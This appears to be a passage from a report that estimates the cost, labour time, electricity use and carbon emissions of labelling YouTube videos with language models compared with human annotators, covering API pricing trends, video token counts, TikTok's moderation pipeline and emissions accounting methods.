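The hybrid pipeline needs 300 hours of machine time, 76% less than the 1,240 hours of machine time for full LLM labelling. With either method, someone still has to write the program, watch for errors and check a sample of the labels, which takes about as long whether the calls finish in a day or a week.

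### A price needs a date

The cost of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly. In 2021, Wang and colleagues paid $40 per million tokens for GPT-3, a much weaker model than Haiku, and that is 400 times Haiku's input price. If we assume that the cost of the same performance falls tenfold in a year, a six-month-old estimate would be about 3.2 times too high.

Cheap models also became cheaper during 2026. The YouTube job would have cost $9,100 with GPT-5.6 Luna until late July 2026. OpenAI then cut the model's input price from $1 to $0.20 and its output price from $6 to $1.20, which reduced the bill to $1,820 (*Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum). By late September, GPT-6 Luna would have done the job for $891.

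OpenAI's most capable models became more expensive over the same period. GPT-5 costs $1.25 and $10, GPT-5.5 costs $5 and $30, and GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50. For a researcher who always used the newest of these, the YouTube bill would have risen from $11,800 to $45,500 and then to $89,100. Anthropic's Opus models became cheaper, falling from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, though Anthropic now also sells the more expensive Fable.

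Both trends can hold because the same performance keeps getting cheaper, while someone who always buys the best model pays for performance that a labelling task may not need. Researchers get the savings only if they switch models. GPT-4o still cost $2.50 and $10 in September 2026, the same prices Jung and colleagues had assumed. Each switch adds to the fixed cost because the prompt has to be tested on the gold-standard set again.

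Google Cloud's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50. Excluding thinking tokens, the YouTube job would cost $6,680 before the change and $13,400 after it. A published cost estimate should therefore state the exact model, the date of the price and any discounts. It should also give the token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost at new prices, as in the table above for Jung's figures.

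### Is the price the cost?

The complaint that AI companies sell at a loss is part of a broader objection that Hartmann makes in the pronoun study, published in November 2026. Hartmann argues that a price is only what the seller chooses to charge, while the cost is the hardware, energy and other resources the work uses. Hartmann adds that running the models on a university's own machines would have cost more than the study spent on them. On this view, the $104 that Morin and Marttinen Larsson paid in API fees shows that their project was affordable, but not that it used few resources.

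The restaurant review study's rates for a self-hosted model, $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens, allow a rough check on whether small models' prices depend on subsidies. At those rates, the YouTube job would cost between $410 and $2,040, a range that includes Haiku's $891. This suggests that cheap LLM labelling would remain cheap without subsidies, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic covers its costs, since Haiku may be larger than the self-hosted models. The comparison also leaves out the wages of whoever maintains the university's machines, which could easily exceed the cost of running the model.

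Outsiders can't check the most expensive models this way, because they can't run them on their own hardware. If the true cost were five times the price, Haiku would cost about $4,450, or about 1.3% of the $349,000 for research assistants. Fable would cost $356,000, slightly more than the research assistants. A large enough subsidy could therefore reverse the comparison for a frontier model, but it would have to be far larger to do so for a small model.

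Hartmann also counts losses that would not appear in the price even if providers charged the full cost. Student assistants learn research skills by annotating, and they lose that training when a model takes over. Their mistakes can also be useful. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. The LLMs mostly applied this rule as written, but many human annotators labelled the words as generic, and their comments revealed that the instructions were inconsistent. Hartmann then revised the categories for future work.

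## What changes when the model has to watch the video?

In Jung and colleagues' estimate, GPT-4o receives only each video's title, description, transcript and tags. A model that also receives the images and sound can detect things that nobody says aloud, but each video then takes many more tokens. People also need much longer than three minutes for many videos if they watch them in full instead of skimming the transcripts.

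### What text and frames each miss

Myths about addiction treatment are mostly spoken claims, so a transcript contains most of the evidence. It leaves out on-screen text, gestures and tone of voice, and a video without speech has no transcript. Jung's experts also relied on transcripts, and watched a video, at double speed, when it had none. The gold-standard labels were therefore partly based on the same incomplete evidence as the models' labels, so Jung's tests could hardly detect what the transcripts left out.

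The small model in the hybrid pipeline received even less, only the first 1,024 tokens of each video's combined text. At 150 spoken words a minute and four tokens for every three words, that is about five minutes of speech, or less once the title and description are counted. A myth in the second half of a ten-minute video could affect the label only if the pipeline passed the video on to GPT-4o.

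Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, looked for YouTube clips of people interacting, without on-screen text. Three annotators judged 298 videos from the title and description and then from the video itself, and the majority labels agreed for 83.6%. After watching, the annotators rejected 31 of the 100 videos they had accepted from the text and accepted 18 of the 198 they had rejected. (The totals of 100 and 198 follow from the published costs.) Using the text alone, they had therefore found 69 of the 87 suitable videos, or 79%.

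Some of those changes may be second thoughts, because the annotators often disagreed with each other too. The criteria were also unusually visual, and the annotators had no transcripts. The loss for opioid myths is probably smaller, but only a similar test on those videos could confirm that.

Sampling frames from a video also loses information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, describe a system at TikTok that finds videos breaking the platform's rules. The model receives each video's text, including a transcript, and 16 evenly spaced frames. It misses fast movements that fall between frames and violations that are only audible, and it can't tell when a video is silent. Chen and colleagues call these failures relatively rare, but TikTok videos are short, and 16 frames from a ten-minute video would be about 38 seconds apart.

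### How video becomes tokens

Before a model processes a video, software picks out still frames at regular intervals and converts them and the sound into tokens:

**input tokens = seconds of video × (frames per second × tokens per frame + audio tokens per second)**

Google's Gemini models use one frame per second unless the user changes the rate. According to Google's *Media resolution*, each frame takes 70 tokens by default and 280 at high resolution for Gemini 3 and 4, and sound adds 25 tokens per second at any setting. A second of video therefore takes 95 tokens by default or 305 at high resolution. Google's *Video understanding* gives rates that come to about 100 and 300 tokens per second, but the difference is too small to matter for a budget.

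The default resolution is enough for most descriptions of what happens in a video, and Google recommends the high setting only for dense on-screen text or small details. The frame rate is set separately. A lecture may need less than one frame per second, while fast action needs more.

### A ten-minute video, 164,085 times

The transcript of a ten-minute video of speech has about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens. The video itself, sent as sound and one frame per second, has 57,000 tokens, more than 28 times as many. The table uses the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is $0.75 per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and then doubles.

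| Input | Tokens per video | Price per video | 164,085 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2,000 | $0.0015 | $246 |
| Transcript and 16 still images at low resolution | 6,480 | $0.0049 | $797 |
| Sound and one frame every five seconds | 23,400 | $0.018 | $2,880 |
| Sound and one frame per second | 57,000 | $0.043 | $7,010 |
| Sound and one frame per second, high resolution | 183,000 | $0.137 | $22,500 |
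| Sound and five frames per second | 225,000 | $0.169 | $27,700 |

These are calculations from Google's rates, not published totals. They assume that every video is ten minutes long and is sent to the model once. They leave out instructions, worked examples and output.

Reducing the frame rate saves less and less, because the sound always takes up 15,000 tokens. At one frame every five seconds, the sound makes up 64% of the input. A project that needs only the words and an impression of the setting can send a transcript and a few still images for about a ninth of the default price.

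Showing the model a video once takes only slightly more tokens than Jung's eight text prompts, which total about 48,500 tokens per video. Asking about each myth separately would be far more expensive with video. Eight calls per video at the default settings would cost $56,100 for the whole dataset.

Caching could reduce that to about $11,900, plus a storage fee, because Google charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. To get this discount, the researcher has to put the video before the instructions in the prompt, because the video is now the longest part that the calls share.

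The total also depends on the mean length of the videos. The YouTube search results that Mohammed and colleagues collected had a median length of 5.5 minutes but a mean of 23.1, because a few were extremely long. If every video in Jung's dataset were 5.5 minutes long, processing them at the default settings would cost about $3,860. With a mean of 23.1 minutes, it would cost $16,200. Mohammed and colleagues searched for emotions and social settings, not drugs, so the lengths of Jung's videos may differ. But YouTube's metadata includes each video's length, so a researcher can add up the actual minutes before paying.

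Some models also charge more per token for long prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. At high resolution, a ten-minute video costs $0.37, but an eleven-minute video exceeds 200,000 tokens and costs $0.81. Cutting long videos into parts would avoid the higher rate, though the model could then miss a connection between the parts.

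For long videos, Google also offers an "agentic" mode, in which the model first reads the transcript and then loads only the frames or sound it selects. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens, but the price falls by less. PPC Land describes a Google chart in which Gemini 3.7 Flash answers questions about hour-long videos for about $0.25 each with fixed sampling and about $0.10 in agentic mode, while accuracy rises from about 87% to 90%. The $0.25 is close to the $0.26 that the formula above gives for an hour of video at the default settings.

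Agentic mode suits questions whose answer is in one scene. It may save much less when the model has to confirm that a video contains none of eight myths, because a myth could appear at any point. Google recommends fixed sampling for clips under five minutes and for questions about the whole video.

### How long do people need?

For human viewers, the equivalent formula is:

**labour hours = hours of video × working time per hour of video**

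The second factor is at least 1 at normal speed and at least 0.5 at double speed. The next table is again based on ten-minute videos and the $42.59 an hour that a research assistant costs a private employer.

| Task | Minutes per video | Labour hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung's estimate | 3 | 8,204 | $349,000 |
| Watching at double speed | 5 | 13,674 | $582,000 |
| Watching at normal speed | 10 | 27,348 | $1,165,000 |

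An expert can't watch a ten-minute video or read its transcript in three minutes. Watching at double speed takes five minutes, and reading the 1,500-word transcript at 250 words a minute takes six. In three minutes, an expert can watch six minutes of video at double speed or read the transcript of a five-minute video, so the estimate implies skimming for anything longer.

Skimming may be good enough. Jung's guidelines asked the experts to start with the title and description and then use the content to understand the video's overall premise. But a skimmer can easily miss a single remark in a long interview. A project that needs to catch such remarks should budget by video length instead of a fixed time per video.

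Mohammed and colleagues also assumed three minutes per video at $8 an hour, so watching all 298 videos would cost $119. With one of the models, their LLM filter cut this to $46, but it also rejected 24 of the 87 suitable videos. If the videos were as long as the average search result, watching them all in full at normal speed would cost about $918. The filter's percentage saving would hardly change, because almost all of the cost is viewing time with or without the filter.

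Marking when events begin and end takes longer than giving a video one label, because people have to pause and rewind. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style footage. Each labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggestions from a program based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The suggestions saved time on average, but 28% of the volunteers were no faster with them.

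The volunteers left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so most of the time saved can't have come from accepting suggestions as they were. Some said the suggestions helped them decide how to divide the video. The study's averages across both conditions work out to about 43 seconds per marked segment, including viewing. At that pace, a ten-minute video with 20 events would take about 14.5 minutes to label, or 1.45 times its length. The ratio would differ for footage with fewer or less obvious events.

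Drawing boxes around objects is slower still. Suppose a ten-minute video shows three people throughout, and an annotator draws a box around each of them in one frame per second, taking five seconds per box. The job takes 2.5 hours, or 15 times the length of the video. Boxing them in all 25 frames per second would take 375 times its length. These ratios rest on invented figures, but they show why annotation software often lets people mark a few frames and fills in the boxes between them. Even at one frame per second, the whole YouTube dataset would take about 410,000 labour hours.

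### What TikTok saved

Chen and colleagues measured how long people and models took to label short videos at TikTok. People took 35 to 80 seconds per video. The fastest model, which TikTok had trained for one type of violation at a time, took less than 2 seconds. A slower system took 10 to 30 seconds because it could look up examples, recheck the rules and zoom in on part of a frame.

For simple rules, the company accepts a model's label when the model's confidence is very high, and otherwise a person looks at the video. If the person's label differs from the model's, a second person decides. For more subjective rules, the model replaces one of two human reviewers. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate advertising, with labels as good as those from people alone.

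The financial savings are less certain. Chen and colleagues estimate that a commercial model costs 34% to 51% as much per video as a human label, and that using one for clickbait would save 25% to 34% of the total cost. These savings match a calculation that charges the model only for the 52% of work it takes over. But the model has to process every video before anyone knows which labels to accept. Including the cost of processing them all reduces the saving to between 1% and 18%. A model run on TikTok's own computers costs 6.8% as much as a person, so the saving would be about 45% instead of the published 48%.

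A research project could not easily copy the fast model, which TikTok trained on one to five million human-labelled videos per type of violation. At 35 seconds each, a million labels take about 9,700 hours, more than Jung's estimate for labelling all the YouTube videos by hand. TikTok can spread this one-time labour over about 200,000 videos a day. A project with one dataset would do better to use an existing model and use its labour hours for a gold-standard set.

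### The electricity for watching

Chen and colleagues report computing time but not electricity use. Processing 200,000 videos takes 11.1 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip with the fast model and 83.5 hours with the slower system. If the chip draws 700 watts, about the maximum for the common server version, the fast model uses 0.04 Wh per video and the slower system 0.29 Wh. These figures cover one type of violation and 16 frames per video, and exclude cooling, the rest of the server and the energy for training.

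Users of Gemini can't make the same conversion, because Google's guides to video input give token counts but no watt-hours or chip hours. The fixed figure per query that Jung and colleagues used for text gives absurd results for video. At 3 Wh per query, eight text prompts for each of the 164,085 videos would use 3,938 kWh, while one call per whole video would use 492 kWh. Watching would appear to need an eighth of the electricity of reading, although the model processes more tokens to watch a video.

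Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can measure the difference in energy use by labelling the same few hundred videos twice, once from transcripts and once with frames and sound, and recording the whole machine's power use each time. The sample should include some long videos, since those account for much of the total.

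## How much electricity does LLM labelling use?

At the 3 Wh per query that Jung and colleagues assumed, full LLM labelling of the YouTube videos would use 3,938 kWh. More recent estimates for a short chatbot query are about a tenth as high, which would reduce the total to about 400 kWh. Jung's prompts are much longer, averaging 6,067 tokens, and allowing for their length gives a total of roughly 900 to 1,900 kWh for a model like GPT-4o.

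Researchers can measure the electricity a model uses on their own hardware, but for a model behind an API they have to estimate it from token counts.

### Metering a model on one's own hardware

Energy is average power multiplied by running time. A meter at the wall socket measures all the power the machine draws. Software that reads the graphics chip's power sensor is more convenient, but it misses the main processor, the memory and the fans. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) reports that the eight Nvidia H100 chips in a common server can draw 5.6 kW together, while the whole server can draw 10.2 kW. A reading from the chips alone could therefore miss almost half the power.

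Researchers who don't measure electricity use often estimate it from the chip's rated power, which is roughly the most it can draw. Jung and colleagues did this for the small classifiers in their hybrid pipeline, which ran for 233 hours on an Nvidia A40 chip rated at 300 watts. This gives 69.8 kWh. Chips usually draw less than their rated power. Epoch AI cites tests by Microsoft researchers in which chips running language models typically drew 60% to 80% of it. At 70%, Jung's classifiers would have used 49 kWh, plus the electricity used by the rest of the machine, which the estimate leaves out. The chips in the Microsoft tests reached full power while processing input, so 70% may be too low for labelling jobs with long prompts and short answers.

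Training used 64.8 of the 69.8 kWh. Jung and colleagues trained 27 versions of the classifier for each of the eight myths, which took 216 hours. Labelling the whole dataset took another 17 hours and 5 kWh, or about 0.004 Wh per label.

A chip that draws little power can still use a lot of energy per label. Epoch AI describes a test of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The chips drew only about a quarter of their rated power, yet each query took about 4 Wh because the server handled just 558 requests an hour, one at a time. Commercial services process many requests together (batching). *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study published in *Joule* in 2026, concludes that tests without batching and similar techniques overestimate the energy use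 of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. A research team with its own server should therefore batch its items and switch the machine off afterwards, or its labels could easily take more electricity than a provider's.

### From tokens to watt-hours

For a model behind an API, Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, use a formula that comes to:

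**Wh per request = server power in watts × (input tokens × seconds per input token + output tokens × seconds per output token) / 3,600 × data-centre overhead × fleet overhead**

The seconds per token are the server's time divided among all the requests it handles at once, so they are much shorter than the wait a user notices. The data-centre overhead covers cooling and losses in power conversion. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes an accounting method for companies, gives an overhead of about 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.56 for the average data centre worldwide. Garland and Heneghan take their fleet overhead of 1.31 from Oviedo and colleagues. It includes 8% for demand that varies over the day, 10% for the network and 10% for spare servers. These percentages are mostly assumptions, since providers don't publish them.

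Reading a token takes less energy than writing one, although both take roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it can fetch its parameters from memory once and use them for thousands of tokens. It writes its answer one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each, so the chip sits idle much of the time while they load. Batching narrows the gap, because each fetch is then used for several users' answers.

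Suppose a server draws 7 kW, reads 30,000 tokens a second and writes 4,000. These rates are invented but plausible for eight H100 chips running a model with 100 billion active parameters, Epoch AI's assumption for GPT-4o. Each of Jung's calls would occupy the server for 0.20 seconds of reading and 0.04 seconds of writing. That would use 0.46 Wh, or 0.67 Wh after multiplying by overheads of 1.1 and 1.31. The whole job would use 876 kWh. In this example, an output token takes 7.5 times as much energy as an input token, but reading still accounts for 85% of the total.

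Under the same assumptions, a short chat with 500 input and 300 output tokens uses 0.26 Wh, close to the published figures for typical queries. Using this figure for Jung's prompts would underestimate the job's electricity use by a factor of 2.6.

Most changes that reduce the API bill also save electricity. Caching the 4,067 tokens of instructions and examples would cut the 876 kWh to about 380 kWh, ignoring the energy needed to store and retrieve the cached text. One combined call per video would use about 250 kWh. But 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens per call would add about 920 kWh.

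Researchers disagree about how much energy a model uses to read a token compared with writing one. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, give a simplified formula in which an input token takes three times as much energy as an output token for prompts as long as Jung's. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that models read input tokens in parallel. The formula also counts six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training, while Epoch AI and Garland and Heneghan count two. Vartziotis and colleagues' evaluation assumes that the chip handles one request at a time, so the formula is a poor guide to a busy commercial service.

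### Where the 3 Wh came from

Jung and colleagues took the 3 Wh from Alex de Vries's 2023 article, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. According to Epoch AI, de Vries started from an outside estimate of the computing power that ChatGPT needed in February 2023. That estimate assumed a model with 175 billion parameters running on Nvidia's older A100 chips, and queries with 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. De Vries then assumed that the servers ran at maximum power.

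Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o in 2025. A 500-token answer takes 100 trillion operations, at two operations per token for each of 100 billion active parameters. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed it achieves only a tenth of that in practice, so the answer takes about one second of chip time. Each chip, with its share of the server and data centre, can draw up to 1,500 watts, and at 70% of that, one second uses about 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI attributes the difference from the earlier estimate mainly to the shorter answer, ahead of the newer chip and the smaller model.

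De Vries's assumptions are also wrong for labelling because they include too much output, which takes more electricity per token than input. De Vries assumes 6,000 tokens per call, 2,000 of them output. Jung's calls average a similar total, 6,211 tokens, but only 144 of those are output.

### What the newer figures imply for the YouTube job

Several other estimates for ordinary queries are close to Epoch AI's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in 2025, and Google put the median text prompt in its Gemini app at 0.24 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues simulated large open models and found a median of 0.31 Wh.

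The estimates agree partly by luck, because they have different system boundaries. Google's estimate includes idle servers. Oviedo and colleagues add fleet overhead only when they calculate totals for many queries, and this overhead raises their estimate from 0.31 Wh to 0.41 Wh. Altman didn't define an average query.

None of these figures suits long labelling prompts. Oviedo and colleagues assume 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens. In their formula, energy depends mainly on the output, though they acknowledge that very long inputs would use substantially more energy. Their estimate rises to 3.91 Wh for reasoning models that generate a median of 5,000 tokens.

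Epoch AI estimates that a query with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would take about 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 input tokens almost 40 Wh. Subtracting 0.3 Wh for the output leaves 2.2 Wh for reading 10,000 tokens. Scaling this down to 6,067 tokens gives 1.33 Wh, and Jung's short answers add 0.09 Wh, for a total of 1.42 Wh per call. Scaling in proportion to length is approximate, because part of the energy for reading grows with the square of the prompt's length. However, a curve through both of Epoch AI's long-input figures gives nearly the same total for the job, about 1,800 kWh instead of 1,870 kWh.

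| Basis | Wh per call | YouTube job | Emissions at 0.374 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median chat prompt | 0.24 | 315 kWh | 118 kg |
| Oviedo and colleagues, typical query | 0.31 | 407 kWh | 152 kg |
| Token formula with invented speeds | 0.67 | 876 kWh | 328 kg |
| Epoch AI, scaled to Jung's prompts | 1.42 | 1,870 kWh | 698 kg |
| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* | 2.29 | 3,000 kWh | 1,120 kg |
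| De Vries, as used by Jung and colleagues | 3 | 3,938 kWh | 1,473 kg |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long reasoning | 3.91 | 5,130 kWh | 1,920 kg |

Only the 3,938 kWh figure and its corresponding emissions come from a published estimate for this job. The last row would apply only if the model wrote thousands of reasoning tokens per label.

The 3,000 kWh estimate is weak support for Jung's figure because it rests on a guess about prompt and answer length. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens for large providers. It derives both rates from Google's 0.24 Wh for a median prompt by assuming a total length of about 500 tokens, because Google didn't publish one. These rates match a prompt of 375 tokens and an answer of 125. If the median prompt instead had 100 tokens and the answer 400, the same 0.24 Wh would imply 0.18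 and 0.55 Wh per 1,000 tokens, and the YouTube job would use about 1,580 kWh. The method also multiplies by the data-centre overhead, which Google's figure already includes. Correcting only this would reduce the 3,000 kWh to 2,730.

A range of 900 to 1,900 kWh therefore seems reasonable for GPT-4o. The lower end is about what an average US household uses in a month, based on Epoch AI's figure of 10,500 kWh a year. A model with fewer active parameters would need less. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, activates 37 billion parameters. If its speed rose in proportion to the reduction in active parameters, the token formula would give about 320 kWh.

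Electricity is a small part of what the researcher pays. US electricity costs roughly $0.15 to $0.20 per kWh (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). At those prices, 900 to 1,900 kWh would cost about $130 to $380, compared with $21,800 for the GPT-4o calls, so an API price is a poor measure of energy use.

The hybrid pipeline uses less electricity than full LLM labelling under any of these assumptions, but the percentage saved varies. Jung and colleagues estimate that it uses 282 kWh, a saving of 93%. At 1.42 Wh per LLM call, it would use 170 kWh and save 91%. At 0.31 Wh per call, it would use 92 kWh and save only 77%, because the small classifiers would still use 69.8 kWh.

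These estimates will age quickly. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that Google cut the electricity for a Gemini prompt 47-fold in one year, while Oviedo and colleagues cite the same Google study for a 33-fold reduction. Even a 33-fold reduction would make a two-year-old estimate useless for a current model.

### Why a typical request gives the wrong total

Garland and Heneghan simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on models that resemble today's largest. The median request took 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh. The mean is higher because the most demanding 10% of requests used 57.8% of the electricity. A hundred requests would therefore take about 80 Wh, although multiplying the median by 100 gives only 30 Wh.

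Labelling calls vary much less than the requests in that simulation, so the gap between median and mean should be smaller, but it won't disappear because some videos have very long transcripts. Jung and colleagues recorded the mean number of tokens per call, so the estimates above largely allow for this.

Energy estimates also need to count model calls instead of labels or visible prompts, because an agent that searches the web before it labels an item may call the model several times. Garland and Heneghan modelled a university with 20,000 students, where students and staff send 17.2 million messages a year, resulting in 19.4 million model calls. Multiplying the number of messages by the median energy use gives about 5,100 kWh. The full model gives 17,300 kWh, 3.4 times as much, although its range is wide (3,100 to 47,100 kWh). In their scenario for 2030, with many more agents, the simple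 multiplication would underestimate electricity use by a factor of about 15.

### From kilowatt-hours to carbon

Emissions depend as much on where the electricity comes from as on how much the model uses. The next table applies several grid emission factors to both ends of the range for GPT-4o.

| Source of electricity | kg per kWh | At 876 kWh | At 1,870 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.041 | 36 kg | 76 kg |
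| United Kingdom | 0.218 | 191 kg | 407 kg |
| US grid region that includes Virginia | 0.282 | 247 kg | 526 kg |
| US average used by Jung and colleagues | 0.374 | 328 kg | 698 kg |
| Natural gas only | 0.537 | 471 kg | 1,002 kg |
| India | 0.671 | 588 kg | 1,252 kg |

The Virginia factor comes from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, and the factors for the other countries and natural gas come from Garland and Heneghan. For the US average, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 0.341 and Garland and Heneghan give 0.384, partly because their figure covers the whole life cycle, including emissions from building power plants and supplying fuel. The difference is about 13%, much less than the uncertainty about energy use.

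Emissions estimates can depend heavily on the accounting method. A location-based figure uses the average emissions rate of the grid where the data centre is. A market-based figure also counts the provider's contracts for clean electricity. For training Llama 3.3, Meta reports 11,390 tonnes of location-based emissions and zero market-based emissions. Google's published emissions per prompt imply a market-based factor of about 0.125 kg per kWh, a third of the US average.

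Critics of market-based figures argue that buying certificates doesn't necessarily reduce what power plants emit. Supporters reply that ignoring contracts gives providers no reason to buy clean power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting both market-based and location-based figures, along with the electricity used, so that readers can apply a different emissions factor.

An API customer often can't tell which grid supplied the electricity, since providers may route requests to any of several data centres. Some data centres also generate their own power, which a grid average leaves out. About 30% of planned US data-centre capacity would have on-site generators, and nearly three quarters of that would run on natural gas.

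### Water and hardware

Data centres use water for cooling, and so do many of the power stations that supply them. No provider's figures are enough to calculate how much water a labelling job uses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* includes water in its template for provider reports and gives 0.12 litres per kWh as a sample entry. If that were a real value, 876 kWh would require about 105 litres on site, not counting the water used by power stations.

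The emissions from making the chips are probably small for this job, but the standard way of estimating them can overstate them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts them at 0.017 kg per million tokens for large providers, or 139 kg for the 8.15 billion tokens of the YouTube job. It divides the 164 kg emitted in making one H100 by a four-year life and 2.4 billion tokens a year. That is only 76 tokens a second, which is far too slow for a job that is mostly reading. At the speeds in the token formula above, the job would occupy a chip for about 695 hours. If the chip works half the time for four years, the job's share of the emissions from making it would be about 7 kg, or 9 kg with an extra 40% for the rest of the equipment.

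Epoch AI also concludes that making AI chips takes much less energy than running them. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, used an average of 2.7 gigawatts in 2023. The AI chips it made that year draw power in the same range, but they run for several years, and much of TSMC's electricity went into other products.

### How much of the training should a label carry?

Training a large model causes thousands of tonnes of emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes 10,000 tonnes, based on Meta's figure, and spreads them over 100 trillion tokens, a guess at how much text a model processes in its lifetime. This adds 0.1 kg per million tokens. The YouTube job's share would be 815 kg, more than running the model emits in most of the estimates above.

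If the model processed 10 trillion tokens in its lifetime, the share would be about 8,150 kg, and with 1,000 trillion, 82 kg. No provider of a leading closed model publishes its lifetime token count. In the paper's example of a company that uses a chatbot, training accounts for 5% to 83% of the total over the same range of token counts.

A labelling job's share of the training energy also depends on whether that energy is divided by message or by token. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 million kWh. ChatGPT's users sent a billion messages a day, and GPT-4o had been available for nine months. Dividing the energy equally among those messages gives 0.18 Wh each, if GPT-4o answered them all. Counting each of Jung's calls as one message gives the job a share of 236 kWh, or 88 kg. Dividing the energy equally by token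 would assign a long labelling prompt as much as an answer of the same length, although reading takes much less computing.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as training. Companies run many experiments and train models they never release. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of the research computing at each of three AI companies, so including the rest could more than quadruple the total. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot includes a share of the development energy.

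Some would leave out the electricity used for training. Epoch AI points out that models don't wear out, so another query doesn't make the next training run happen sooner. This is a good argument when a researcher is deciding whether to run one more job on an existing model. It is weaker for the industry as a whole, because companies train new models expecting people to pay to use them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats a trained model like a factory, whose construction emissions are shared across everything it makes, but recommends reporting training emissions separately until there is an agreed way to divide them.

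Jung and colleagues count all of the training of their small classifiers but none of the training of GPT-4o. Counting GPT-4o's training at 0.1 kg per million tokens would add 815 kg to full LLM labelling and 44 kg to the hybrid pipeline.

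## What is the carbon footprint of a human annotator?

Jung and colleagues estimate that full LLM labelling of the YouTube videos would emit 1,473 kg of carbon dioxide and the hybrid pipeline 106 kg. They report the clinical experts' hours and cost in dollars, but not their emissions. Other labelling comparisons often omit human emissions too, which can make human labelling seem carbon-free.

An estimate of an expert annotator's carbon footprint depends mainly on the system boundary, meaning which emissions are counted. It can cover only the annotator's computer, add the office and the commute, or assign the job a share of all the person's emissions, including those at home. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's carbon footprint, makes the same point about models.

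### Only the computer

A laptop that draws 50 watts uses 410 kWh in 8,204 hours, which causes about 153 kg of emissions at the US average. If only the computer counts, the experts' emissions are less than half the low end of the 328 to 698 kg estimated above for GPT-4o.

The 50 watts is an assumption. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, assume 75 watts for a laptop and 200 for a desktop computer, which would give 230 kg and 614 kg. If the experts and the model use equally clean electricity, one can skip the emissions and calculate a break-even power:

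**break-even power = the model's electricity use / labour hours**

An annotator's computer would use as much energy as GPT-4o if it drew between 107 and 228 watts. An ordinary laptop draws less than that, but a 200-watt desktop may use more energy than the model. With three experts per video, the break-even range falls to between 36 and 76 watts, and even laptops could use more energy than GPT-4o.

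An LLM job that used less energy would also cause lower emissions than the laptop. One combined call per video would cause about 94 kg of emissions, and the hybrid pipeline about 64 kg at 1.42 Wh per call.

Emissions from making the computer matter more for human annotators than for the model, because a laptop serves one person while a data-centre chip serves many users at once. If making a laptop emits 300 kg and the laptop lasts 7,000 working hours (both assumed figures), the YouTube job's share would be about 350 kg, more than twice the emissions from the laptop's electricity. Manufacturing and electricity together would emit about 500 kg, which is in the middle of GPT-4o's range.

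### The office and the commute

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026), a study of software that extracts data from invoices, uses a carbon footprint of 3.5 kg per office worker per day, which covers commuting, heating, ventilation, air conditioning and office equipment. The experts' 8,204 hours are about 1,026 eight-hour days, so their footprint would be about 3,590 kg, five to eleven times that of GPT-4o.

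Commuting can change this estimate substantially. If an annotator drives 20 miles a day in a car that emits 0.4 kg per mile (invented but plausible figures for the United States), the commute adds 8 kg a day, or 8,200 kg over the whole job. In mild weather, an annotator who works from home may cause few emissions beyond those from the laptop.

Gosmar and Zenezini apply their figure to a company that handles 100,000 invoices a year. They estimate 17.7 tonnes of emissions for manual processing by 23 full-time staff, and 5.4 tonnes for AI processing with seven staff, who check 15% of the invoices. The 69% saving comes almost entirely from employing 16 fewer people. On their assumptions of 0.5 Wh per query and two queries per invoice, the model's queries account for about 45 kg of emissions a year, including data-centre overhead.

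Their result therefore depends on the number of staff, which looks far too high. At their reported 120 seconds per invoice for manual work, 100,000 invoices take 3,333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Their estimate allows 20 people for data entry and validation, plus three for supervision, training and audits. Checking 15,000 invoices at 45 seconds each would take 188 hours, but they allow five people for it. They say the staff numbers include overheads beyond direct processing, but that hardly accounts for a factor of ten or more.

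### A share of the person's whole footprint

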